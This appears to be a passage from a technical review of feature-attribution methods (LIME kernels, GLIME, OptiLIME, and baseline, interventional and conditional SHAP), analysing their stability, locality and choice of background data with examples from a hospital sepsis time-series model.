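Some algorithms sample until they have found the top K inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker note that one of them guarantees only that every input on its list is within a chosen tolerance of the true top K. A tolerance of 0.001 is more than seven times the average attribution in the hospital record, so many different lists could satisfy it. Correcting for every possible comparison would leave almost no ranking confirmed, because the record has 27.7 million pairs of inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests avoid this correction,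 but they have the limits described in the previous section.

Chen and colleagues checked rankings on small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each, using boosted trees so that they could compute the exact values. The estimated order of the inputs matched the exact order considerably better as the number of coalitions rose from 500 to 100,000. But a correlation over all 3,072 inputs does not show whether the first ten are right, and 100,000 coalitions is only 33 per input. The same ratio for the hospital record would require about 240,000 coalitions, or 24 million model calls with 100 background rows. Treating the record as 20 time windows instead would raise the average attribution from 0.00013 to 0.05 but make the explanation less detailed.

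## LIME's local weighting in many dimensions

LIME's kernel, which gives more weight to samples close to the input being explained, can fail in two opposite ways when there are many features. Distances grow with the number of features, so a kernel of fixed width σ gives almost every sample a weight close to zero. If the software widens the kernel to compensate, all samples get nearly the same weight and the explanation is no longer local. The default settings of the LIME package mostly lead to nearly equal weights, although the best-known diagnosis of LIME's instability concerns vanishing weights.

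### Weights close to zero

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability on images to very small weights. If a sample lacks r of the image's regions, its squared straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the full image, measured between the vectors of ones and zeros, is r. Its weight is therefore

π = exp(−r/σ²)

With σ = 0.25, 1/σ² is 16, so each additional missing region divides the weight by e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million.

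LIME removes each region with probability one half, so a typical sample of an image with 20 regions is missing ten of them and has a weight of e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample missing only one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 in 100,000 samples (21/2²⁰) are missing at most one region.

When the weights are tiny, the penalty in LIME's ridge regression dominates and pulls all attributions towards zero, because it does not shrink along with the weights. Small weights would not cause this problem in an ordinary regression, which has no penalty, because multiplying all weights by the same number doesn't change the result.

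LIME can still rank attributions that are almost zero, but the ranking is mostly due to chance. Among 1,000 samples of the 20-region image, the most intact one usually lacks about three regions and has millions of times the weight of any sample lacking four. In a fit with an intercept, the unaltered image determines the intercept, and the attributions come almost entirely from the one or two most intact samples. If the model's output is lower without those three regions, they rank highest, whatever the rest of the image contains. With a new random seed, the most intact sample lacks three other regions, so the ranking changes.

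Tan and colleagues measured this instability on 100 photographs from ImageNet, explaining each with ten random seeds. They kept the division into regions fixed, so all differences came from sampling. At σ = 0.25, the average Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. For one example image, it was still below 0.4 with 16,384 samples. A score of 0.4 is close to chance for many images, since two random sets of 20 regions out of 40 score about 0.33.

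The linear models also fitted badly, with an R² (the share of the variation in the outputs that the model reproduces) close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to the combination of small weights and the penalty, but their tests suggest that the weights matter more. At small widths, giving all samples the same weight made LIME clearly more stable, while removing the penalty made it only slightly more stable. Even without a penalty, a few nearly intact samples dominate the regression, and they are too few to determine all the coefficients.

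### What the LIME package does by default

The width of 0.25 is the LIME package's default for images, but the package combines it with a different distance. Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, as the original LIME paper recommends for images. The source code of LIME shows that the image explainer uses cosine distance unless the user changes it. For a sample that keeps a share q of the regions, this distance is

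D = 1 − √q

It never exceeds 1, however many regions the image has. A sample with half its regions has a distance of 0.29.

The code also takes the square root of the original paper's kernel, so the weight is exp(−D²/(2σ²)). The sample with half its parts removed gets a weight of 0.50, or 0.25 without the square root. The table compares the settings for samples with half their parts removed. For tabular data, LIME treats an input as removed when its value moves to another range.

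| Setting | Distance | Width | Weight, 20 inputs | Weight, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in *GLIME* | Euclidean | 0.25 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻³⁴⁷⁴ |
| LIME package, images, distance changed by the user | Euclidean | 0.25 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷³⁷ |
| LIME package, images, default | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME package, text, default | cosine × 100 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME package, tables, default | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of inputs) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

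The diagnosis therefore applies to users who switch to Euclidean distance without changing the width. To give a half-removed sample a weight of 0.50 with that distance, they need a width of about 2.7 for 20 regions and 19 for 1,000. With the package's actual defaults, the weights of 1,000 samples of a 20-region image add up to about 500, and the penalty shrinks each attribution by less than 1%. Tan and colleagues' broader conclusion, that LIME's widely used default parameters should not be expected to give meaningful explanations, therefore does not follow for those defaults.

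Default image explanations can still vary between runs for other reasons, including sampling error. The regions can also change, because the package draws a new random seed for the segmentation algorithm on each call unless the user supplies one.

Other software uses different defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* wraps the same image explainer but sets the width to 25 instead of 0.25. With cosine distance, every sample would have a weight above 0.999. DEEL-AI's explanation library uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. According to its documentation, users should adapt the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all weights may be close to zero. Two analysts who report using "LIME with default settings" may therefore have used very different kernels.

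### Weights that are almost equal

For tables and flattened time series, LIME's documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. By default, LIME also divides the values of each numerical input into quartiles, four ranges with equal shares of the training data, and records only whether an altered value falls in the same quartile as the original. The largest possible distance between two records of d inputs is therefore √d, so the default width is always 75% of that distance.

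This choice keeps the weights from approaching zero. If r of a sample's d inputs land in a different quartile, its weight is exp(−r/(1.125d)), which is never below 0.41. But in almost every sample about three quarters of the inputs change quartile, so the weights hardly differ. In the hospital record with 7,440 inputs, a typical sample changes about 5,580 of them, and two thirds of all samples have weights between 0.511 and 0.516.

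Turning off the quartiles gives a similar result. Suppose that LIME standardises each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and draws altered values from a normal distribution. For an input with the value x, the squared difference between the altered and the original value has a mean of 1 + x² and a variance of 2 + 4x². For a typical patient, x² averages 1. The squared distance over d inputs then has a mean of 2d and a variance of 6d, so its spread relative to its mean is

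√(6d) / (2d) ≈ 1.22 / √d

The table shows this spread and the weights of samples within one standard deviation of the average distance. In the last column, the width stays at 2.37, the default for ten inputs.

| Inputs | Relative spread of squared distances | Weights, default width | Typical weight, width fixed at 2.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.08 to 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 600 | 5% | 0.15 to 0.18 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
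| 1,000 | 4% | 0.16 to 0.18 | 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| 7,440 | 1.4% | 0.165 to 0.173 | 10⁻⁵⁷⁴ |

As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest points from a given point end up at almost the same distance, an effect called *distance concentration*. Visani and colleagues use it to explain why LIME does badly on models with many variables. When they applied LIME to a credit model with 100 variables, almost all the variables got similarly small attributions.

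That example is weak evidence, because a regression with equal weights can still separate important inputs from unimportant ones. If the credit model were linear, equal weights would give the correct coefficients. The similar attributions could also come from sampling error or from a model that relies slightly on many variables.

Equal weights also stop LIME from describing the individual case. With quartiles and independent sampling, the attribution for a patient's lactate becomes the model's average output when lactate is in the patient's quartile, minus its average output when lactate is in the other three. Both averages run over random values of all the other inputs. Suppose high lactate raises the predicted risk by 0.4, but only if blood pressure is in its lowest quartile. LIME would then give high lactate an attribution of about 0.1 for every patient who has it, although the actual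 effect is 0.4 for those with low blood pressure and zero for everyone else.

When LIME doesn't group feature values into quartiles, by default it draws the altered values around the average of the training data, so the samples don't depend on the patient. If the samples are also weighted equally, every patient gets the same coefficients.

### Why a narrower kernel does not restore locality

For the hospital record with quartiles, reducing σ enough to give near and distant samples different weights again would make the weights so small that the penalty would pull every attribution to zero. The default σ is about 65. It would have to fall to about 4.3 for the weights of two samples to differ by a factor of 2.7 when their squared distances are one standard deviation apart, and the average weight would then be about 10⁻⁶⁵.

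Dividing the weights by their average would solve the problem with the penalty, but the samples would still be far from the patient. Even the closest of 5,000 samples would differ from the patient in roughly 5,440 of the 7,440 inputs. No weighting can recover the model's behaviour near the patient from samples that are all so different. A larger sample, such as S-LIME might use, would make the explanation more repeatable but hardly more local.

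The LIME package has an option to centre the samples on the record being explained instead of the training average, but it still changes each input by about one standard deviation of the training data. With thousands of inputs changing at once, the altered record remains far from the original.

LIME's text explainer avoids the problem by sampling differently. It first chooses how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random. In a text with 1,000 different words, about a tenth of the samples keep at least 900 of them, and those samples have weights of about 0.98 or more. A sample that keeps half the words has a weight of about 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has about 0.02. The spread of weights is the same for a text of any length, although a sample that counts as close to a long text may still be missing a hundred words.

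### Sampling near the input instead of reweighting

GLIME, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, also changes the sampling. A sample's influence on the regression depends on how often LIME draws it and how much weight it gets, so the weights can move into the sampling probabilities. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, each region stays in the image independently with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

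and every sample counts equally. With enough samples, it converges to the same attributions as LIME with the same Euclidean kernel.

Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples each method needs. LIME's bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of regions, while GLIME-Binomial's does not. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove this. The bounds are also of little use for choosing a practical number of samples. At σ = 0.25, the bound for GLIME-Binomial contains the factor e⁶⁴, which is more than 10²⁷.

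In the experiments on photographs, GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. The table shows the Jaccard index for the top 20 regions and the probability of removing a region, calculated from the formula. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the features instead of removing regions. ALIME, an earlier variant of LIME, measures distances with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its input.

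| Width | Chance of removing a region | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples | ALIME, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

GLIME-Binomial's stability score at a width of 0.25 is probably near-perfect because the explanations contain no information. For an image with 40 regions, the formula implies a chance of less than 1% that any of 1,024 samples lacks even one region, so the model would receive the same unaltered image 1,024 times. The experiment's code may not follow the formula exactly, since the scores are slightly below 1 and Tan and colleagues report a better fit than LIME's. But stability drops as soon as the sampler starts removing regions,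 which supports this interpretation.

At a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial removes regions almost as often as LIME does and weights all its samples equally, but its index is still only 0.661 with 1,024 samples. The remaining instability is ordinary sampling error, which no choice of weights would remove.

GLIME-Gauss is stable at every width, but it measures how the model responds to small changes in the input rather than how much each feature contributed compared with a background value. With many samples, its attributions converge to the model's average gradient around the input, which the older method SmoothGrad also computes. In a sepsis model, if the predicted risk is already 0.99 and small changes in lactate no longer affect it, the average gradient for lactate is close to zero, even if replacing the reading with a background value would lower the risk considerably.

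Distance concentration also affects GLIME-Gauss. Adding noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of d inputs moves the record a distance of about σ√d. With σ = 0.1, that is about 0.3 for ten inputs and 8.6 for 7,440. To explain behaviour within a fixed distance, a user would have to reduce σ as the number of inputs grows. The σ√d estimate is consistent with Tan and colleagues' observation that their explanations fitted the model best at distances larger than σ.

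They also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding of the image, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. The second difference is large, but if LIME ran with the same settings as in the other experiments, its near-zero weights put it at a disadvantage that most users of the package would not face.

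### What very wide and very narrow kernels compute

Without a penalty, and with independent sampling, LIME's coefficient for a player is that player's average effect on the output when each other player is present with probability p, which depends on the width.

With a very wide kernel, p is one half, so all coalitions count equally and the average effect is the *Banzhaf value*, another solution from game theory. With a very narrow kernel, p approaches 1 and the attribution becomes the drop in output when only that player is missing, known as *leave-one-out*. For the model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ from the first section, LIME's coefficients are 4 + 6p, 2 and 6p, so the first and third grow as the kernel narrows.

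| Kernel | p | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (Banzhaf) | 1/2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| σ ≈ 1.2 | 2/3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Very narrow (leave-one-out) | close to 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The prediction exceeds the background prediction by 12, so the leave-one-out values add up to 6 too much. Leave-one-out assigns the full joint term to both x₁ and x₃, because removing either input eliminates the term. The Banzhaf values match the Shapley values here only because the model has no joint effects of three or more inputs.

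Larger joint effects are likely in time series, where a model may respond to any of several similar readings. Suppose a patient has a high temperature in each of 24 hours, and any one high reading is enough to raise the model's output by 1. Removing one hour changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives every hour zero. The Banzhaf value is also almost zero, since an hour matters only when the other 23 are all missing. If the output instead rises only when all 24 readings are high, leave-one-out gives every hour the full effect.

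| What raises the output by 1 | Leave-one-out, per hour | Banzhaf, per hour | Shapley, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 24 high readings | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.042 |
| All 24 high readings together | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.042 |

A LIME explanation with a wide kernel could therefore miss a fever that fully determines the prediction. Shapley values avoid this because they give every coalition size the same total weight, including sizes that independent sampling almost never produces.

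The package's default kernel widths are close to the wide extreme. For an image with 20 regions, the default kernel raises the average share of regions present only from 50% to about 54%, and with more regions the effect disappears. For tables split into quartiles, an altered input stays in its original quartile only a quarter of the time, so the wide limit is not the Banzhaf value. With many inputs, LIME instead measures each one's effect when about 75% of the others have changed.

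Wide kernels have an advantage in robustness. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, calculate how far a list of attributions can move relative to a change in the list of all 2ᵈ model outputs, one for each coalition of the d inputs. With 20 inputs, the limit is 4.6 for leave-one-out, 0.32 for Shapley values and 0.002 for Banzhaf values. Averaging over many coalitions smooths out isolated changes, while leave-one-out uses only two outputs per input. If every output may shift by up to the same maximum amount, however, all three methods have the same worst-case limit.

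### OptiLIME's compromise between stability and fit

A user has to choose a width between these extremes. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, treat this as a trade-off between stability and fit. Widening the kernel lowers R², because a linear model approximates a curved function less well over a larger region. It also makes repeated runs agree better, because regression estimates coefficients more precisely when the inputs vary more. They confirmed both trends on a curve with a single input.

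In OptiLIME, the user sets a target fit, such as R² = 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. Since stability tends to rise with width, this should give the most stable explanation at that level of fit. Each trial width requires a new LIME run, and R² varies between runs, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which can handle noisy measurements. In the example with one input, the search used 20 random widths followed by 40 refinements. With 5,000 samples per run, 60 runs would take 300,000 model calls, or five minutes at one millisecond each.

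The method also worked on a model that uses 79 features to predict the risk of death, trained on health records of 14,407 people. With a target of 0.9, the search chose a somewhat wider kernel for one person than for another. An additional year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the first person, at age 65, and by 0.79 points for the second, at age 49. A single width for all patients would have suited at least one of them less well. The published explanations cover only these two people, so they don't show how often the search succeeds.

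Visani, Bagli and Chesani also argue that LIME should not use a ridge penalty. Such penalties help with noisy data, but LIME's samples contain no noise because each output is exactly what the model returns. In their example, the default penalty badly distorted the explanation at small widths. The argument is convincing when there are far more samples than inputs. With 7,440 inputs and 5,000 samples, LIME must still apply some penalty or select features first to produce a single answer.

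The trade-off that OptiLIME relies on also weakens as the number of inputs grows, because changing the width has less effect on the relative weights. For the hospital record with quartiles, reducing σ from 65 to 20 leaves the weights of typical samples within about 5% of one another. But the 5,000 weights then add up to only about 5, so the default penalty noticeably shrinks the attributions. A search over widths would mostly measure the effect of the penalty and might not reach a target of R² = 0.9 at any width.

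## How removed inputs are replaced, and how the choice changes the result

The background values that LIME and SHAP substitute for removed inputs determine what an attribution measures. If a sepsis model predicts a risk of 0.7, an attribution of +0.2 for lactate could compare the patient's reading with that of one healthy person, with those of patients in general, or with what a doctor would expect given the patient's other measurements. These comparisons can give different attributions even when the calculation has no sampling error.

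### Three definitions of a removed input

The baseline, interventional and conditional versions of SHAP differ only in v(S). Let R be the removed inputs and x_S the kept values of the explained input x.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is the reference input, such as all zeros.
- Interventional, also called marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, z_R) over all background rows z.
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(z) over only those cases z that match x on the inputs in S.

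KernelSHAP takes all the replacement values for an altered input from one row of the background data, so they are consistent with each other but may conflict with the input's remaining original values. LIME's tabular explainer draws each replacement value separately, so the replacements may also conflict with each other.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of v(S) as often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation and recommends that studies report it. If a hospital reports only "SHAP values", readers cannot tell which comparison the values represent.

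### Two correlated inputs, three different answers

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a patient has a fever at hour 24 and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is the same for hour 23. Half of all patients have a fever at each hour, and the two readings agree for 90% of patients. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores hour 23. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with a fever at both hours. The table gives v(S) for each coalition and the resulting attributions.

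| | Baseline (zeros) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Keep both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Attribution of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under conditional SHAP, keeping only x₂ gives 0.9 because 90% of patients with a fever at hour 23 also have one at hour 24. The attribution of x₂ is then ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2, although the model never uses it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the extreme case, in which the two inputs always agree. The ignored input and the one that determines the output then each receive 0.25.

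Interventional SHAP, in turn, can base its attributions on inputs that never occur. Suppose the readings always agree and another model computes 6x₁ − 5x₂. This model matches f = x₁ for every real patient, but interventional SHAP also runs it on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it returns 6 and −5. The attributions are 3 and −2.5, even though the model's output for real patients stays between 0 and 1. Conditional SHAP gives both inputs 0.25 for either model.

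*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any linear model, an input's interventional attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The paper also simulates the conditional version with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), using normally distributed inputs that average zero. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent, the conditional attributions are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation rises, the attributions for x₂ and x₃ move from 2 and 3 towards 2.5 each. In the simulation, estimates took longer to settle when the correlation was higher.

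### Why longer inputs make the problem worse

Patterns in a time series often extend over several steps and depend on their order, as Skandali (2026) points out in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*. Removing single hours breaks these patterns. Suppose a patient has a steady temperature of 39 °C for 120 hours and the background patient a steady 37 °C. If each hour has a 50% chance of being replaced, the altered series switches between 39 °C and 37 °C about 60 times. No real patient's temperature does this, and a recurrent network may react to the jumps themselves. With 62 variables, a coalition can also break relations between variables, for example by combining the patient's diastolic blood pressure with a lower systolic pressure from the background patient.

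Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often such combinations lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In ordinary cases, the inputs were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five inputs had the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five inputs. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

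The errors arose because replacing inputs created outliers. When some inputs of an ordinary case near 0 are replaced with values from a case near 1, the detector classifies the result as an outlier. However, the correlations in this test were extreme, and Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distributions exactly because they had designed the data.

With real records, conditional averages are hard to estimate. The obvious method is to look for patients who share the kept values. If the inputs were independent and a match only had to fall in the same quarter of each input's range, fewer than one of the 15,309 patients in Zhou and colleagues' sepsis data would match on seven inputs, on average. Correlation leaves more matches, but a coalition from the hospital record may keep thousands of its 7,440 inputs. Assuming a normal distribution avoids the search but requires estimating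 27.7 million variances and covariances. Marzouk and colleagues proved that even when the distribution is known, exact computation can be hard for a model as simple as linear regression.

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to learn the conditional averages. The first trains a generative model to produce realistic replacements for any set of removed inputs. The second trains a network to predict the original model's output from the kept inputs alone. The second method is more accurate and stable but less flexible. With both methods, errors in the additional model become errors in the attributions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this extra modelling as a disadvantage compared with interventional SHAP.

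### An all-zero series is not neutral

Baseline SHAP avoids both estimating conditional distributions and averaging over many rows, and zero is a common choice of baseline for time series. This choice assumes that zero stands for missing information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this assumption in *TSHAP* (2025) with ROCKET, a classifier that passes a series through many random filters. They trained it on each of 49 two-class data sets and then gave it a series of zeros. For 42 of the data sets, it assigned one class a probability above 0.95.

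SHAP attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the explained series and its output for the baseline that replaces removed inputs. If the baseline is an all-zero series that gets a probability of 0.96 for a class, and the explained series gets 0.98, the attributions sum to only 0.02. They are then either all close to zero, even though the prediction is nearly certain, or large positive and negative values that nearly cancel.

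For two-class problems, Le Nguyen and Ifrim recommend a background with an average prediction of about 0.5. For numerical predictions, they suggest using training examples whose predictions are close to a reference value chosen by the user. The attributions then explain why the prediction is above or below that value.

A reference of 0.5 is less suitable for rare conditions. About 8% of the patients in Zhou and colleagues' data developed sepsis, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.4 has five times the average risk. Against a background with a prediction of 0.5, this patient's attributions sum to −0.1, so the readings appear to lower the risk. A background with a prediction of 0.5 can also be unrealistic. Le Nguyen and Ifrim consider averages of the training series, which can look unlike any individual series.

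### How the choice of background rows changes rankings

Software often uses a random sample of rows in place of the whole training set. An interventional attribution is an average over rows, so this adds a sampling error that evaluating more coalitions does not reduce. If lactate's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 across rows, a sample of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.01.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and ranked the clinical variables by their total attributions over 13,476 admissions. The table shows how well pairs of rankings agreed. The Jaccard index compares which variables fall in each quarter of the ranking. The order score is much stricter because it counts how often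 the same two variables appear next to each other in the same order.

| Background rows | Jaccard index | Order score | Order score, top quarter | Order score, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.269 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.476 |

The middle of the ranking was the least stable. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of most variables' attributions by a factor of roughly 10 to 20, somewhat more than the factor of 10 expected from ten times as many rows. Rankings for one patient would probably vary more, because these rankings combine thousands of patients.

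In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each case five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows, a size that SHAP's tutorials commonly use. For a transformer network trained on consumer-credit data with ten inputs, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of all pairs of explanations. KernelSHAP had evaluated all 1,024 coalitions, so coalition sampling cannot have caused the difference. On two smaller data sets, the figures were 4.4% and 5.9%.

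Explanations were more stable with more background rows. On the credit data, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of explanations with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. For the hospital record, using 1,600 rows at KernelSHAP's default budget would take about 27 million model calls per patient, or seven and a half hours at one millisecond per call.

Using a k-means summary as the background instead of random rows made SHAP explanations much more repeatable, but often moved them away from the result for the full training set. Hwang and colleagues tested this on a decision tree. The top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and in only 6% with random rows. Cluster centres need not resemble any real case, so using them as the background changes v(S).

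Choosing real rows more carefully is a better way to save computation. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small set of rows distributed much like the full data. On four data sets with 7 to 23 inputs, kernel thinning reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 38% to 40% compared with random rows. Across the paper's experiments, it often matched the accuracy of random samples two to three times as large. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second. In Hwang and colleagues' test on credit data, thinning lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, which is still high.

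Hwang and colleagues also explained networks that classify heart-rhythm disorders from 278 inputs. KernelSHAP used 1,024 coalitions and selected ten features per explanation. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of explanations, and two explanations typically shared about five of their ten features. These figures reflect both coalition sampling and background choice, as an ordinary user's results would.

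### Limits on how far attributions can move

The method of replacement also affects how strongly attributions can respond to a small change in the input. For baseline and interventional SHAP, Lin and colleagues prove the limit of 2√d · L given earlier for exact SHAP attributions. For conditional SHAP, their limit is higher:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · (L + 2CM) · ‖x − x′‖

The bound depends on these assumptions:

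- The model's output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, including unrealistic ones.
- The output never exceeds C in absolute value. For probabilities, C = 1.
- A change in the kept values changes the distribution of the removed ones by at most M times the size of that change. The measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

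M is zero for independent inputs and grows with correlation. For two normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M ≈ 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and M ≈ 5 at 0.99. With L = 0.5 and probabilities as outputs, the coefficient of 2√d in the bound is 0.5 for interventional SHAP. For conditional SHAP, it is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.9 and 10.5 at 0.99. Some distributions have no finite M, so the theorem gives no guarantee for conditional SHAP on them. Values from neighbouring hours in a patient record are often very strongly correlated, so the bound may be of little use there.

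Conditional SHAP does better when the model changes instead of the input. The attributions for two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between their outputs. For baseline and interventional SHAP, that largest difference is taken over all possible inputs, but for conditional SHAP it is taken only over realistic ones. The models x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ agree for every real patient, so their conditional attributions must be identical. Their outputs differ by 5 on the two impossible combinations, so their interventional attributions could differ by up to 14.1, and they actually differ by 3.5.

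Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often much too high. In their experiments, though, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce L, had attributions that changed less when the input changed. On a wine-quality data set, this held for all three ways of replacing inputs.

### Should explanations follow the model or the data?

Researchers disagree about whether conditional or interventional SHAP is the right definition. Janzing and colleagues make the best case for interventional SHAP, using a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, and an engineer can set each input to any value. Lactate and blood pressure are correlated in patients, but that correlation plays no part in how the program computes a prediction. Setting one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional SHAP assumes. Interventional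 SHAP also assigns zero to any input the program ignores, as most users would expect. On this view, KernelSHAP's usual shortcut of ignoring the kept values when replacing removed ones is correct, and better estimates of conditional averages would make SHAP worse.

The causal claim applies only to the program, so a large attribution for lactate does not mean that lowering a patient's lactate would lower their risk of sepsis.

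Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit given to the others. Conditional SHAP's attributions therefore depend partly on which unused variables an analyst includes.

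Frye and colleagues make the best argument for replacing removed inputs with values that are realistic given the remaining ones, as conditional SHAP does. Training determines how a model behaves on realistic inputs, but its outputs on unrealistic ones can be almost arbitrary. Interventional SHAP relies on those outputs, so a developer can change the explanation without changing the model's decisions on realistic inputs. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. Interventional SHAP gave sex an overall importance of zero in the retrained network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly.

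Interventional SHAP correctly describes the retrained network, which makes little use of the sex input and reaches the same decisions through correlated inputs. But an auditor looking for discrimination could easily misread sex's attribution of zero as evidence that there is none. Conditional SHAP would flag the association between sex and the decisions, although it could not show whether the network uses sex directly.

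Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. In a test on a loan-default model, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. There, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes.

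The design of the loan test partly determines its result, because the test changes one input while holding the others fixed, which is what interventional SHAP measures. A real applicant who earns more may also borrow less. Both models were linear in their inputs (the loan model in its log-odds), so unrealistic combinations could not produce the erratic outputs that concern Frye and colleagues. The general point still seems right. An engineer who wants to know which hour a recurrent network uses needs interventional values, while a researcher looking for signs of disease may prefer conditional ones. If 24 hourly fever readings are always identical and the network uses only the last, interventional SHAP gives that hour the full 0.5, while conditional SHAP gives each hour about 0.02.

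*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious problems. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) supports this with an example from text, the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. Random and conditional replacement both often misranked "plot" and "but". Conditional replacement can fail here because a likely ending for "is fun but" is negative, so the replacement restores some of the meaning that was supposed to be removed.

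Several proposals try to combine the two approaches. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the effect of the model from the effect of dependence between inputs, so a reader can see both. *RelShap* (2026) allows only background rows and coalitions that produce valid combinations, and works with any method of estimating Shapley values. Leaving out coalitions changes the average that defines a Shapley value, so the results are not directly comparable with those of ordinary SHAP. Validity is also harder to define for some inputs, such as a 120-hour temperature curve, where no simple rule covers every realistic case, than for blood pressure, where systolic must exceed diastolic.

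## Grouping inputs into regions and time windows

Grouping treats several inputs as one player, which LIME or SHAP keeps or removes as a unit. Cutting each variable in the hospital record into ten-hour windows reduces the number of players from 7,440 to 744. If each window covers all 62 variables, only 12 players remain, with 4,096 possible coalitions. With 100 background rows and one millisecond per model call, KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them in about seven minutes, and the attributions then have no coalition sampling error. The default run on the ungrouped record takes 28 minutes and samples only 2.3 coalitions per input.

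LIME's image patches are already groups of this kind, and SHAP can treat a whole sentence in a long text as one player. Time series rarely have such obvious units. Nothing in a temperature record marks where one episode ends and the next begins, so the user or the software has to choose the boundaries. That choice affects the attributions even when KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition.

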